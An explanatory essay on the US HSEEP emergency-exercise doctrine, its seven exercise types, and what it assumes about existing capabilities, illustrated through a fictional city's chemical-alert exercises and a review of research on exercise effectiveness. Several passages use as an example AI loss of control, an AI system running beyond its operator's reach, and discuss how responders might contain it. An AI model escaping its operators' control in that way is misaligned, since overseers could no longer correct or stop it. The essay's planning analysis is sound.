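# The HSEEP exercise progression and its assumption that capabilities already exist

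## What are the seven exercise types, and how do they build on one another?

The Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) is the doctrine that public bodies in the United States use to design, run and evaluate emergency exercises. These rehearsals for emergencies range from a two-hour conversation about a hypothetical flood to an exercise with fire engines, ambulances and actors with painted wounds on a closed road. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), publishes the doctrine. The current edition, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), defines an exercise as any event or activity, "delivered through discussion or action", that serves to develop, assess or validate plans, policies, procedures and capabilities. Writing a plan in a meeting room therefore counts as an exercise, as does testing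 one in the street.

DHS issued the first version of HSEEP in 2002 and a revised version, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program*, in 2007. After Hurricane Katrina, which struck between the two versions, a federal review urged every level of government to use the same exercise doctrine. FEMA encourages organisations to adapt HSEEP to their own needs, but state, local and tribal governments that take certain FEMA grants must send the agency their exercise reports. In a June notice in the Federal Register (2026), FEMA estimated that 253 respondents would submit 471 forms a year, taking 14,458 hours in total, or about 31 hours a form. Those forms include multi-year plans and requests for federal support as well as exercise reports, so the total doesn't show how many exercises were held. Some organisations outside emergency management proper also use the doctrine. The Alabama Department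 of Public Health, for example, says on its *HSEEP* page that it follows HSEEP principles in its own exercises.

FEMA defines a *capability*, the central term here, as the means to accomplish a mission, function or objective by performing related tasks, under specified conditions, to target levels of performance. In other words, it is a job that an organisation can do to a stated standard with the people, equipment, training and plans it has. For example, a city has a capability if it can warn a whole district within 15 minutes, at night, with whoever is on shift, whereas a siren alone is only equipment. The National Preparedness Goal, which defines what it means for the country to be ready, lists 32 "core capabilities". Organisations don't have to work from that list, and FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) 2020 Revision* (2020) includes this flexibility among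 the edition's changes.

FEMA wrote HSEEP for all hazards, so planners can apply the same types of exercise to a chemical spill, a hurricane, an epidemic or AI loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. A program that keeps running on machines its operator cannot reach might meet that definition, but one that misbehaves only until its operator switches it off does not. Fire departments have dealt with chemical spills for generations, while it is much less clear who could do what about a loss of control.

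### The seven types

FEMA sorts exercises into two groups. Participants in discussion-based exercises (seminars, workshops, tabletop exercises and games) talk or make decisions but deploy nothing. Participants in operations-based exercises (drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises) carry out actions in real time, such as opening communications or mobilising crews. The table summarises FEMA's 2020 descriptions in the agency's order.

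| Type | Purpose | What participants do | What is simulated | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Give everyone a common understanding of authorities, plans, procedures and resources | Listen to presentations, expert panels or case studies, with little interaction | Nothing | A report of the discussion and the issues raised, with action items where appropriate |
| Workshop | Build a product, such as a policy, plan or procedure | Share information, work in breakout groups, seek consensus | Nothing, as a rule | Emergency operations plans, mutual aid agreements, standard operating procedures |
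| Tabletop exercise | Discuss a scenario to find strengths and weaknesses in a plan | Apply their knowledge to a facilitator's list of problems, in a no-fault setting | An event, frozen at a given moment | Recommended revisions to plans, policies and procedures |
| Game | Explore the consequences of players' decisions | Make decisions under set rules, often in two or more teams | Operations and their consequences; no real resources | Validated plans, or an evaluation of the resources they would need |
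| Drill | Validate a single function, usually in a single organisation | Perform the function and get immediate feedback against a set standard | The occasion; the function itself is real | A finding on whether people can execute the plan as designed or need more training |
| Functional exercise | Test several functions, and the staff who direct them, under crisis conditions | Run the response in real time from an operations centre or command post | Usually, the movement of people and equipment | An evaluation of the centre's management and staff |
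| Full-scale exercise | Put plans into effect across many agencies at once | Mobilise people and equipment and respond on site | The incident and its victims, with props, effects and actors | Validated plans and an evaluation of resource requirements |

A tabletop exercise and a game can look alike, since both involve people around tables with a made-up emergency. In the basic tabletop that DHS described in 2007, the situation stays constant while the group works through its problems. In the advanced form, a controller introduces new problems one at a time by written message, video or simulated telephone call. In a game, the players' decisions change what happens next, and the players have to deal with the results. On the operations side, a functional and a full-scale exercise may share a scenario and even a script, but they differ mostly in whether anyone outside the operations centre physically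 moves.

FEMA also lists an after-action report as an outcome for all seven types, including seminars. The report records what the exercise showed. It generally contains an overview of the exercise, an analysis of the capabilities the organisers examined, and observations sorted into strengths and areas for improvement. An accompanying improvement plan assigns each corrective action a responsible party and a deadline. During the exercise, evaluators record their observations on forms called exercise evaluation guides, which list the tasks and thresholds to look for. Under the 2007 schedule, the evaluators have a draft within about three weeks, the participating organisations meet to discuss it in the fifth week, and the final version goes out two months after the exercise.

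### Central City and its fifteen minutes

The reasoning behind the order is easiest to follow through a single task. In FEMA's 2020 doctrine, the staff of a fictional town called Central City must receive notice of a hazardous-materials spill, develop a public alert and send it through the city's notification system within 15 minutes of the first notice, in accordance with the communications annex of the city's emergency plan. FEMA uses the town to illustrate a well-formed exercise objective and, three chapters later, a well-formed corrective action, but does not take it through the seven exercise types. The steps that follow do so as an illustration, and the times, faults and fixes in them are not FEMA's.

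A seminar comes first because the participants do not yet share an understanding of the task. Central City's emergency manager presents the annex to the dispatchers, the fire department, the police, the mayor's press officer and the manager of a chemical depot, and explains how the notification system works. FEMA expects limited feedback from a seminar audience, but even one question can reveal a gap in the plan. A dispatcher asks who approves the wording of an alert at three in the morning, and nobody in the room knows. FEMA also gives seminar participants the goal of setting "objectives for future capabilities", which is the only entry in the seven tables that mentions capabilities an organisation has yet to acquire.

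In DHS's 2007 account, the workshop is the second tier. Participants interact more than in a seminar and have to produce something. In the alert example, a dozen of the same people spend a day working out how to send an alert at three in the morning. They draft a procedure that lets the duty officer send it without the mayor's approval, write template messages, and divide the fifteen minutes into three to confirm the notice, seven to write the alert and five to send it. DHS noted that planners often also use workshops to set the objectives, scenarios and evaluation criteria for later exercises, so the same session can decide how evaluators will time the alert and when they will start the clock.

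Once the city has a draft plan, it can discuss a scenario against it in a tabletop exercise. A facilitator describes a tank truck leaking ammonia near a school at 5:40 p.m., and the group talks through the draft. The fire chief notices that the template tells residents to leave, when she would want them indoors with the windows shut. The city rewrites the template, and the draft plan becomes a revised plan. The group can't learn how long the response would take, because someone says "and then we send the alert" and the discussion moves on to the school buses without anyone sending it. DHS acknowledged that a tabletop exercise works by slow-paced problem solving and leaves out the rapid decisions of a real emergency.

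A game restores some of that pressure, though still on paper. One team plays the city, and another plays the trucking company and the people who spread rumours online. The rules fix the wind and how many residents each minute of delay exposes to the vapour. In the first round, the city's team waits until it knows the name of the chemical and sends its alert at minute 14. In the second, it sends a vaguer warning at minute 6, which draws some criticism but leaves far fewer people exposed. FEMA considers identifying critical decision points a major factor in evaluating a game, and here the players have found one. The city changes its procedure so that it sends a warning first and names the chemical later. The game is probably the easiest step in the progression to skip, since a city with a simple enough procedure could go from the tabletop exercise to a drill without missing much.

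The drill is the first exercise in which anyone in Central City operates the real system. The dispatch centre, working without the fire department or the press officer, follows the revised procedure to send a timed test message. The first attempt takes 22 minutes because the duty officer's password has expired. After a new password and four repetitions, the centre takes 11 minutes. The city has now practised the function, which it could not do through discussion alone. FEMA's *Types of Training and Exercises*, a course page for people who assess damage after disasters, describes the drill as a way for participants to practise and perfect one small part of the work before larger exercises combine several functions.

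The functional exercise tests that function alongside the others. Staff from several departments gather in the city's emergency operations centre and work in real time. Controllers feed them events from a master scenario events list, a timed script of messages to deliver and the actions expected in response. Other controllers sit in a simulation cell, often just a room with telephones, and play everyone who is absent: the hospital, the trucking company, a television reporter, a frightened parent. No fire engines are sent out. An alert that took 11 minutes in isolation now takes 17, because the duty officer also answers the hospital's calls. The drill could not have exposed this problem, because everyone knew their own job and the delay came from one person having two jobs at once. The city moves the calls to a colleague, and by the end of the exercise its staff can coordinate.

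Crews deploy in the full-scale exercise, which DHS described in 2007 as a way to implement and analyse plans that organisations have developed in discussion and honed in smaller operations-based exercises. That description is about as direct a statement of the progression as the doctrine contains. Even full-scale exercises use substitutes. In a photograph in Fire Engineering's *The Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program*, a smoke machine stands in for ammonia vapour, and the organisers have used a different type of tank because the correct one was not available. In Central City's exercise, firefighters in protective suits approach a truck, police close the road, and actors carry cards listing the symptoms they are to show. The alert, clearly marked as an exercise message, goes out at minute 13, but the police at the roadblock have a different idea of who decides on the closure,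 and for some minutes they send drivers towards the smoke.

The annex, the participants and the improvement plans link Central City's exercises. The annex gets better with each step. The dispatcher who asked the awkward question at the seminar knows, months later at the operations centre, why the duty officer may send an alert without ringing the mayor. Under the 2007 doctrine, an organisation assigns each corrective action in its improvement plan, tracks it to completion and then validates it during a subsequent exercise, so the faults found in one exercise become part of the subject of another. If a city ran the seven types in the right order but with new people each time, or without following up its reports, the exercises would not build on one another.

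### Why the talking comes first

The most obvious reason for the order is the planning and training time each type requires. According to FEMA's *Continuum of Exercises*, a training page, seminars require the least and full-scale exercises the most. DHS quantified part of this time in an appendix to its 2007 volume, which gives one model timeline for each family of exercises.

| Milestone | Discussion-based exercise | Operations-based exercise |
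|---|---|---|
| Budget and planning team | 5 months before | At least 7 months before |
| Initial planning conference | 3 months before | At least 6 months before |
| Mid-term planning conference | None | At least 3 months before |
| Final planning conference | 6 weeks before | At least 6 weeks before |
| Draft after-action report to the sponsor | 4 weeks after | 4 weeks after |
| Final after-action report | 2 months after | 60 days after |

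Within each family, DHS only ranked exercises by the time they need. Planners generally allow more time for a tabletop exercise than for a seminar or workshop, and still more for a complex full-scale exercise or one that crosses jurisdictions. A team's experience and size also affect the dates.

In the table, a discussion-based exercise takes about seven months from first budget to final report, and an operations-based one takes at least nine. The two differ more in the people and preparation they require. FEMA lists six commonly used documents for a discussion-based exercise and ten for an operations-based one. A discussion needs a room, a facilitator and someone to take notes. An exercise in the field needs evaluators, a plan for real injuries, signed liability waivers from the actors and, where possible, a controller at every venue. It also takes crews away from their ordinary work. Stephanie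 Watkins, writing in the *Journal of the American Institute for Conservation*, reported FEMA's warning that a full-scale exercise can turn into a real emergency when participants get hurt or when fire, water or wind takes it beyond what the organisers intended.

If the fire chief spots the wrong instruction at the tabletop exercise, planners need only rewrite a sentence, but if she first met it in the full-scale exercise, a few hundred people would have spent their day rehearsing the wrong thing. In *Preparedness Exercises*, the practitioner Timothy Riecker gives this as the usual reasoning for holding a tabletop exercise before any operations-based one, so that planners establish that the premise of the plan and the policies behind it are sound before they test the detail. Later exercises also depend on earlier work. A drill measures performance against a standard, which somebody must already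 have written, and if no agency had practised its own part before a full-scale exercise, evaluators would learn little more than that. Both arguments are sensible, but they rest on economy and logic, not on evidence that the order leads to better responses.

Completing the exercises in order can take years. If Central City held all seven in turn and began to plan each one only when it had the final report on the last, the series would take 55 months, or more than four and a half years. This uses DHS's model timelines of seven months for each of the four discussion-based exercises and nine for each of the three operations-based ones. The figure is rough, because seminars need less time than the model allows, large field exercises need more, and planners in practice overlap the work. But it explains why FEMA speaks of a multi-year programme, and it means that the plan from the workshop may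 be several years old when the crews try it out. That delay hardly matters for ammonia, but it might matter a good deal for a hazard that changes from year to year.

### From five steps to a loop

FEMA taught a five-step exercise progression before it taught HSEEP. Watkins lists the steps as orientation, drill, tabletop, functional and full-scale exercise, each more complex than the last so that participants could gain confidence in stages. The agency's independent-study course *Exercise Design* includes a section called "Progressive Exercising", and its closing summary, *Unit 11*, also lists five main types of activity, beginning with the orientation seminar, the drill and the tabletop exercise.

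In the older five-step version, people practised a single response, such as leaving a building in a fire, before they discussed a larger emergency. HSEEP added the workshop and the game, and placed the drill after all the discussion-based exercises. The older order makes sense if the responses are familiar and only their coordination is in doubt, while the newer one suits an organisation that still has to work out its plan. Watkins also notes that participants in the older tabletop exercise answered the simulators' messages without having to worry about facts such as the number of fire trucks available. That freedom helps people think about who should do what, but it limits how far any discussion can be trusted, because a group can resolve an emergency with trucks it does not own.

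In 2007, DHS called the progression the building-block approach, in which linked training and exercises focus on specific capabilities "in a cycle of escalating complexity". FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) April 2013 Revision* (2013) lists the new name, "Progressive Approach", among its key changes. Under this approach, common objectives anchor exercises that grow more complex. FEMA released the next edition on February 5, 2020, according to its *NIMS Alert 03-20* (2020). That edition keeps the name but adds that progressive planning "does not always imply a linear progression of exercise types".

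The same edition still describes a series of increasingly complex exercises, "with each exercise building upon the previous one", which conflicts somewhat with the sentence above. The two statements fit together if the progression is in subject and difficulty and the type of exercise is a separate choice, as FEMA's advice on choosing a type suggests. A discussion-based exercise may be appropriate for reviewing and discussing a new policy or plan, while an operations-based one may be appropriate for assessing whether responders can carry it out. Nothing in that advice depends on which exercise came before. The 2007 volume was already less rigid than its building-block image suggests, since DHS told organisations to choose a type based on the capabilities they wanted to validate, the training and exercises behind them, and the resources they had.

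Riecker goes further, arguing that the building-block idea can mislead. Some procedures are so physical that only an operations-based exercise can test them. A team might write such a procedure in a workshop and go straight to a drill, with no need for other exercises unless it later wants to include the procedure in a larger one. Central City's notification system is arguably an example. A drill would have revealed the expired password within the first hour, while neither the tabletop exercise nor the game helped reveal it. The wrong instruction in the template is the opposite case, because participants in a drill would have sent it out promptly and accurately. Which route is more efficient depends on where the faults lie, and since the city does not know that in advance, running the full sequence helps guard against choosing the wrong one.

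FEMA's second Central City example, a sample corrective action in the doctrine, also conflicts with the idea of a ladder. It addresses confusion within the organisations that respond to hazardous-materials incidents in the city, much like the trouble at the roadblock. Central City is to hold a seminar, rather than a larger exercise or a repeat of the last one, to settle each organisation's roles, responsibilities and authorities. It has 90 days to complete the planning.

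## What does the progression assume already exists?

The seminar that FEMA prescribes can resolve the confusion at Central City's roadblock because the city already has police officers, firefighters in protective suits and a road to close. Its organisations lack only an agreement about who decides what. A city without a fire department could hold the same seminar and gain very little from it. HSEEP relies on a good deal being in place before the first discussion begins. DHS and FEMA state some of these assumptions openly, and the rest follow from how evaluators work.

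### What DHS and FEMA wrote

DHS's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program Volume I* (2007) states the assumption most plainly. It says that exercises let officials and responders try out capabilities that their organisations have already "built up" by planning, training and buying equipment. Exercises then validate the plans, training and equipment, "and the capabilities they represent".

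DHS assumed that somebody had written the plan, bought the equipment and trained the staff, and that the organisation believed these gave it a capability. It did not assume that this belief was correct, since the exercise is meant to check it. Central City had an annex, a notification system and a duty officer with a password, but its staff learned only during the drill that these were not yet enough to send an alert in fifteen minutes.

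FEMA carried the assumption into the 2020 edition, mostly in the tables that describe each type of exercise. Before a drill, clear plans, procedures and protocols "need to be in place", and evaluators measure the results against established standards. In a functional exercise, staff apply established plans under crisis conditions. FEMA also expects organisations to "address known shortfalls prior to exercising capabilities". This is good advice for most shortfalls, because a city that knows its radios don't work should buy new ones before it gathers two hundred people for an exercise. Read literally, though, it means that a city that knows it lacks a capability, but doesn't know how to build it, would never reach the exercise.

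The scripts for operations-based exercises depend on the same assumption. If players miss a key action in the master scenario events list, a controller can send a further message, which FEMA calls a contingency inject, to give them another chance. That works only if whoever wrote the script knew the right action. FEMA also wants the objectives to be achievable and the scenario to be realistic and challenging "so participants can meet the objectives". Planners who follow this advice have a reason to leave out any task they believe nobody can perform.

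Congress used similar language in the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006. The act requires FEMA to run a national exercise program "to test and evaluate" the national preparedness goal, the incident management system and "other related plans and strategies", as quoted in the Federal Register notice of June 2026. In the same notice, FEMA describes the HSEEP forms as a way to validate current preparedness capabilities. Congress did not ask organisations to look for capabilities that no plan mentions, though none of this forbids it.

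### From a hazard to a finding

Evaluation starts long before the exercise, with a Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA). A community uses it to answer three questions, which Georgia's emergency management agency lists in GEMA/HS's *Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment*: which threats and hazards could affect the community, what impacts they would have, and what capabilities the community should therefore have. The matching steps in FEMA's *Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA) Stakeholder Preparedness Review (SPR)*, a course page, are to identify the hazards, give them context and establish capability targets. For Central City, the hazard might be an ammonia leak, and the context a tank truck near a school at 5:40 p.m. with 40,000 people downwind. The target would then concern how quickly the city can warn them. (The 40,000 is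 invented, like the other Central City figures below, except for FEMA's fifteen minutes.)

Communities set most of their targets within the national list of core capabilities. FEMA's *Core Capability Development Sheets* (2019) arrange the list under five mission areas: prevention, protection, mitigation, response and recovery. The five areas have 48 entries in total, or 32 without repeats. GAO, the audit office of Congress, counts 15 capabilities that apply to response. Eleven apply only to response, such as mass search and rescue, one also applies to recovery, and three apply to all five areas: planning, operational coordination, and public information and warning. Most of the names would be familiar to anyone who has worked in an emergency service.

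A capability target turns one of these broad jobs into a threshold. FEMA builds each target from a critical task (the specific action), an impact (the size of the job), and a timeframe, and supplies standard sentences with blanks for the numbers. For public information and warning, a community fills in how soon after notice of an incident it will deliver reliable information, to how many people, and how many of those have limited English or other particular needs. The fifteen-minute alert in the doctrine is an exercise objective, but it is easy to convert into a target. Central City could commit to reaching 40,000 people within 15 minutes, including 3,000 with limited English. If the alert went out at minute 14 in English only, the city would meet the time limit but might not inform the 3,000 people with limited English.

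Before any exercise takes place, communities also compare themselves with their targets on paper. States and territories that receive federal preparedness money do this every year in a Stakeholder Preparedness Review. According to the State of Oklahoma's *Stakeholder Preparedness Review (SPR)*, they report the capability they have lost, sustained and built since the last review, and sort their gaps under planning, organisation, equipment, training and exercises. The review is a self-assessment, and not all practitioners trust it. Riecker (2025) wrote in *2024 National Preparedness Report* that the share of communities that feel they have achieved their target is often the most subjective part of the process and "sometimes smoke and mirrors". That is a good argument for exercises, which can at least partly test such estimates.

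The exercise planning team then uses the organisation's priorities to set the objectives of one exercise, and identifies the capabilities, targets and critical tasks relevant to those objectives. It lists the targets and tasks on the exercise evaluation guide. FEMA suggests taking the tasks from an organisation's operations plans, its standard operating procedures, or the standards of a discipline such as firefighting. It adds that the tasks reflect activities that "emergency managers routinely plan for". If an organisation draws the tasks from its own plans, the guide will list tasks that those plans already contain.

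After the exercise, the evaluators ask what happened and "What was supposed to happen based on current plans, policies, and procedures?" They then ask whether there was a difference and what impact it had. In Central City's drill, the plan allowed 15 minutes and the first attempt took 22, which was 7 minutes, or 47 percent, over the limit. An evaluator who timed each stage could also show where the delay occurred. The city had allotted 3 minutes for confirming the alert, 7 for writing it and 5 for sending it. If those stages took 3, 7 and 12 minutes, the entire delay occurred in sending the alert.

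The evaluators still have to explain why the alert was seven minutes late. FEMA recommends root cause analysis, in which they trace each event back to the one that caused it. The alert was late because the duty officer could not log in. The password had expired because nobody had used the account for months. The after-action report records the late alert as an area for improvement, and the improvement plan assigns a named person to replace the password and start a monthly login test by a set date. When the centre later takes 11 minutes, it is four minutes under the limit. All of this depends on the written 15-minute limit, without which the evaluators could have reported that the alert took 22 minutes but not that it was late.

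### Writing a target for AI loss of control

Anyone evaluating a response to AI loss of control in this way must start with a target. None of the 32 core capabilities is about AI. The nearest by name is cybersecurity, one of four areas that FEMA lists as continuing challenges for emergency managers in a national report drawing on 2023 data. Public information and warning, Central City's own concern, is another. The prevention mission area would fit the subject poorly, since FEMA limits it to acts of terrorism. The 2020 edition lets organisations use their own capabilities, so they can still set a target without an entry on the national list.

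Some of the standard targets carry over easily. For operational coordination, FEMA leaves blanks for how soon after an incident responders set up a joint structure, how many jurisdictions and partner organisations it covers, and how long they maintain it. Planners could specify a structure that is set up within two hours of a confirmed loss of control, covers three states and twelve partner organisations, and is maintained for fourteen days. Evaluators could check every number. But this target measures how quickly people can assemble and how long they can keep working together, not whether there is anything they can do once assembled.

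FEMA's sample target for hazardous materials is a better model for the response itself. In it, a community commits to assess, contain and begin to clean up releases from a stated number of sites within a stated time. A version for AI might read: "Within (time) of an incident, (owner) will locate, contain and begin to remove an AI system that is running on (number) machines beyond its operator's reach."

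The task is a complete sentence, but it doesn't specify what responders would do. When firefighters contain an ammonia leak, they close a valve, patch the tank or spray water on the vapour, and they have procedures for doing so. Containing an AI system might mean cutting the power to a data centre, blocking network traffic, cancelling the system's access to accounts or freezing the money it uses to pay for computing. Different people would carry out each of these actions, and any of the actions might fail if the system has copies elsewhere. Without an operations plan, a standard procedure or a professional standard to draw on, the planners have to make up the critical task themselves.

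FEMA's three-part target has no field for an owner, so the blank for one is an addition. This hardly matters for an ammonia spill, since everyone knows who responds to chemical spills. FEMA's development sheets name typical partners for each capability, but separately from the target. A target for AI could therefore specify a task, size and time limit even if no organisation had the authority or the technical access to meet it.

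Planners would also find it hard to specify the size of an AI loss-of-control incident. A city can count leaking tanks, but these planners would first have to decide whether to count machines, copies, accounts or affected companies. The count might rise while the responders worked. Planners could assume a number for the scenario, as they already do with wind speed, but they would not have the equivalent of the generations of past spills that help fire departments choose a realistic one.

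That leaves the time limit. Central City's fifteen minutes can be based, at least in principle, on a physical fact about how soon the vapour reaches the school. For an AI system, planners would have to estimate how quickly control becomes harder to regain, and they have little to base that estimate on. If they set the limit at 24 hours and the team took 31, the evaluators could report the seven-hour gap as confidently as the seven-minute one, but nobody would know whether 24 hours would have been soon enough.

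Nothing in HSEEP fills these blanks. AI developers and cloud companies may have internal procedures that fill one or two of them for machines they run themselves, but a procedure that starts with the operator switching the system off does not cover cases where the operator cannot switch it off.

### Four kinds of gap

An exercise can go badly for four reasons: people carry out a sound plan poorly, the plan is missing or contradictory, a known resource runs short, or the hazard requires a capability that nobody has or has even specified. Evaluators who compare performance with the plan will catch some of these problems far more reliably than others.

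Exercises are best at detecting poor performance. The late alert was easy to detect because the city had a workable procedure and an explicit time limit, so the evaluator had to do little more than time it. But comparing performance with the plan relies on the plan being sound. If dispatchers promptly sent a template with the wrong instruction, they would meet their target, and the evaluators would record a strength.

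Arguments tend to reveal contradictory plans. When the police and the fire department each think they decide on the road closure, an evaluator who asks what was supposed to happen gets two answers and can write both down. A missing plan is harder to catch, because the question has no answer and the evaluation guide may not list the missing step. FEMA does have evaluators ask whether plans and procedures "support activities and associated tasks", and an attentive evaluator will notice that the players are improvising. The dispatcher at Central City's seminar found such a gap without any form, by asking who approves an alert at three in the morning. The method works fairly well for missing plans as long as someone present knows that the decision will come up.

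Communities can measure shortages largely by counting, and they can do much of that without an exercise. In their reviews for 2023, jurisdictions reported meeting on average only 59 percent of their targets for mass care, which includes emergency shelter, according to FEMA figures in American Rifleman's article *FEMA Notes Decline In Disaster Preparedness*. A county at that average that aimed to shelter 10,000 people would be 4,100 places short. Communities in FEMA's Region 10, in the north-west of the country, reported that their capability for sheltering and relocation assistance had fallen by about 30 percent within the year. Even if Riecker is right that such figures are soft, they show that jurisdictions can record a shortage and track it over time. An operations-based exercise can add a harder test, because responders may actually run out of resources.

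When nobody has a capability, the result of an exercise depends on whether anyone has described it. Suppose Central City wanted to clear ammonia vapour from a whole district within five minutes, and no fire department anywhere could do it. The planners could easily write that target, and the evaluators would correctly record that zero out of one districts had been cleared. In practice the planners would probably leave the target out because FEMA wants achievable objectives, but the method itself would still work.

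If nobody has described a capability, it has no target, no critical task and no line on the form, so evaluators have nothing to compare the performance with and can't calculate what percentage of the target was met. Players in an exercise on AI loss of control could set up their joint structure in 90 minutes, brief the public on time and earn a strength for every task on the guide while the AI system kept running. A careful evaluator would surely mention this in the notes, but would be relying on their own judgement because the forms wouldn't prompt it.

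### The case that exercises also build

This argument may be unfair to HSEEP, because much of the text supports another reading, in which exercises create capabilities as well as test them. In FEMA's definition of an exercise, the first of three purposes is to "develop" plans and capabilities, ahead of assessing or validating them. Workshops exist to produce plans and agreements. According to FEMA, the goals of a seminar include objectives for future capabilities, and players in a game can evaluate potential as well as existing strategies. In 2007, DHS wrote that discussion-based exercises help people get to know an organisation's "current or expected capabilities", so it did not assume that everything under discussion already existed.

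Both agencies also expect exercises to reveal gaps. DHS called well-run exercises the most effective means of, among other things, "identifying gaps in resources". After referring to capabilities that organisations have "built up", DHS explained that evaluation highlights shortfalls in planning, organisation, training and equipment, that these shortfalls guide spending, and that the resulting priorities become the basis for later exercises. In this context, "built up" describes one stage in a repeating cycle. A city might find in March that it has no way to warn people who don't speak English, pay for translated templates in the summer and drill with them the following year.

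The evaluation rules are also looser than the forms suggest. FEMA's definition of an area for improvement includes outcomes that "did not meet expectations or intent", which doesn't require a written plan. Besides the guide, evaluators can use interviews, feedback forms and the hotwash, a discussion with the players straight after the exercise. If the players intended to stop the AI system and could not, the evaluators can record that. And in the risk assessment, before anyone designs an exercise, communities ask what capabilities they should have, which can include ones they lack.

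Much of this is right, and it shows that HSEEP can do more than test what is already there. Suppose two towns each own half the foam needed to fight a large fuel fire, so neither has the capability alone. If they hold a workshop and agree to lend each other their foam, they have the capability between them, at least on paper, without buying anything. The authority that Central City gave its duty officer is similar. When the missing piece is an agreement, a decision or a written procedure, people can supply it by talking, and a workshop is a sensible way to organise that. They still need to have the other pieces, or know where to get them.

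The argument from gaps is weaker. FEMA mostly uses "gap" to mean the distance between a current level and a target, as when it tells organisations to use exercises to "evaluate current capability levels/targets and identify gaps", so somebody must already have set the target. The risk assessment is the natural place to name a capability that nobody has, but a community completes it before the exercise, and the standard target sentences steer it towards the national list. FEMA assigns setting objectives for future capabilities to the seminar, the exercise with the most lecturing and the least discussion, and offers no method for doing it.

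The follow-up to an exercise also favours familiar problems. FEMA wants corrective actions to be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. Central City can reasonably promise to plan a seminar within 90 days, but not to find a way of containing an AI system. It could promise to commission a study by then, which would be a respectable corrective action. HSEEP allows an organisation to discover that it lacks a capability, but gives it little help in doing so.

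### Where the assumption holds

How much must already exist depends on the type of exercise. The table gives a judgement for each type, based mainly on FEMA's 2020 descriptions.

| Exercise | What has to exist beforehand | Does it presuppose a capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Seminar | A subject, and people who know something about it | No |
| Workshop | People who can agree on a product, and the parts they will combine | Only the parts |
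| Tabletop exercise | A scenario, and a plan if the aim is to validate one | Sometimes |
| Game | Rules or umpires to settle what each decision achieves | In the rules |
| Drill | A procedure, working equipment and a standard | Yes |
| Functional exercise | Established plans, a staffed operations centre and a script of expected actions | Yes |
| Full-scale exercise | All of the above, plus crews and equipment to deploy | Yes |

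The three operations-based types practically have to make this assumption, since nobody can time a crew on a task that has no steps. FEMA allows drills on new equipment and new procedures, but even then the equipment has arrived and someone has written the procedure. The drill tests whether people can use them.

The tabletop exercise is harder to classify. FEMA's goals for its participants include validating plans and procedures, which must already exist, and discussing concepts. A town with no plan at all could still benefit from discussing the ammonia leak, but the evaluators would have little to compare the discussion with and would have to rely on what the participants happened to notice.

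A game needs no plan either, but it needs a way to decide what the players' actions achieve. FEMA lets organisers script the consequences in advance or settle them during play. In a game about chemical spills, the designers can look up roughly how much an order to stay indoors reduces residents' exposure. If a team in a game about AI loss of control orders a data centre to cut its power, somebody has to decide whether the AI system stops, and they have to guess if no one has ever tried it.

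## Is there evidence that the progression works?

Researchers can study whether people who rehearsed for chemical spills, epidemics and bombings responded better when one happened. Most who have done so work in health care, and they have studied hospitals and public health departments far more often than fire crews or mayors.

The case for the progression combines three claims. There is a lot of evidence, much of it weak, that exercises improve participants' knowledge and confidence, and fairly good evidence that they reveal real weaknesses in plans and organisations. Nobody seems to have tested HSEEP's own claim that going through the exercise types in order works better than relying on any one type.

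### Knowledge, confidence and performance

In a 2017 scoping review, Elena Skryabina and colleagues surveyed 86 published studies of exercises for health emergencies. Straight after an exercise, participants knew more about emergency plans and procedures, felt more competent and confident, and better understood their own and their partners' roles. The reviewers couldn't tell whether these gains lasted or led to better responses, because only a few of the studies had followed participants back to their jobs or into a real emergency.

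Some later work has a longer follow-up. *Hospital preparedness exercises for paediatric mass casualty incidents* (Baxter, Ahmed and Lee, 2026) reviews 17 observational studies of training for incidents with many injured children. Six measured staff more than once over the following weeks or months, and the gains often lasted up to six months. In one, an emergency department held weekly "disaster huddles" of about seven minutes for half a year. Staff carried out more of the critical actions over time but didn't get significantly faster.

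Baxter and colleagues rated the overall risk of bias in these studies as high to very high. Dropouts are one reason for caution. In one study, only 14 of 42 participants took the final quiz, four months after the training. If the people who had forgotten the most were the least likely to take it, the average score made the training's effects look longer-lasting than they were.

*Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies* reports on performance, which is a harder test than knowledge. Four Swiss hospital pharmacies each went through two full-scale exercises at least four months apart. The scenarios were a major road accident and a terrorist attack, each with about fifty casualties, and assessors checked which of the expected actions the staff carried out. On average, the pharmacies completed 69 percent of the actions in the first exercise and 84 percent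 in the second. The time they needed to gather a crisis team fell from 23 minutes to 5. These are large improvements, but the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of them came from staff getting better at handling disasters and how much from learning what an exercise involves.

The same doubt applies to *Impact of Emergency Preparedness Exercise on Performance*, a study of a statewide tabletop exercise on hazardous materials. Hospitals that had exercised at least three times in the past three years did significantly better on objective measures than the rest. Neither hospital size nor the number of training courses staff had recently attended made a difference. But hospitals largely choose how often they exercise, and a well-run hospital may both exercise more and score better. The study also measured performance in an exercise, which is what the hospitals had practised.

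Not everyone has found clear benefits, even for professionals. In a later review, Eric Carlström and colleagues call Perry's 2004 article the first to examine how exercises affect professional emergency personnel, and describe the outcomes it reported as rather limited.

### Two exercises and a bombing

Occasionally a real emergency happens soon enough after an exercise that researchers can ask responders about both. On 22 March 2017, 108 people from health organisations in the Manchester region, mainly commanders, spent a day at a tabletop exercise called Elsa, working with a new plan for distributing casualties among the region's hospitals. A week later, Exercise Socrates tested the plan in real time, with 187 simulated casualties from an imagined attack on Manchester airport. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed hospital treatment.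 The health service was still refining the plan, but used it that night.

In *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020) surveyed 86 health staff who had responded to that year's attacks in Britain, 79 of them in Manchester. Thirty-six had taken part in one of the recent exercises and 50 had not. Those who had taken part rated their own training 3.61 on average, against 3.06 for the others. The researchers compared the groups on 18 such measures, so one difference might have appeared by chance, but this one is large enough to make that unlikely.

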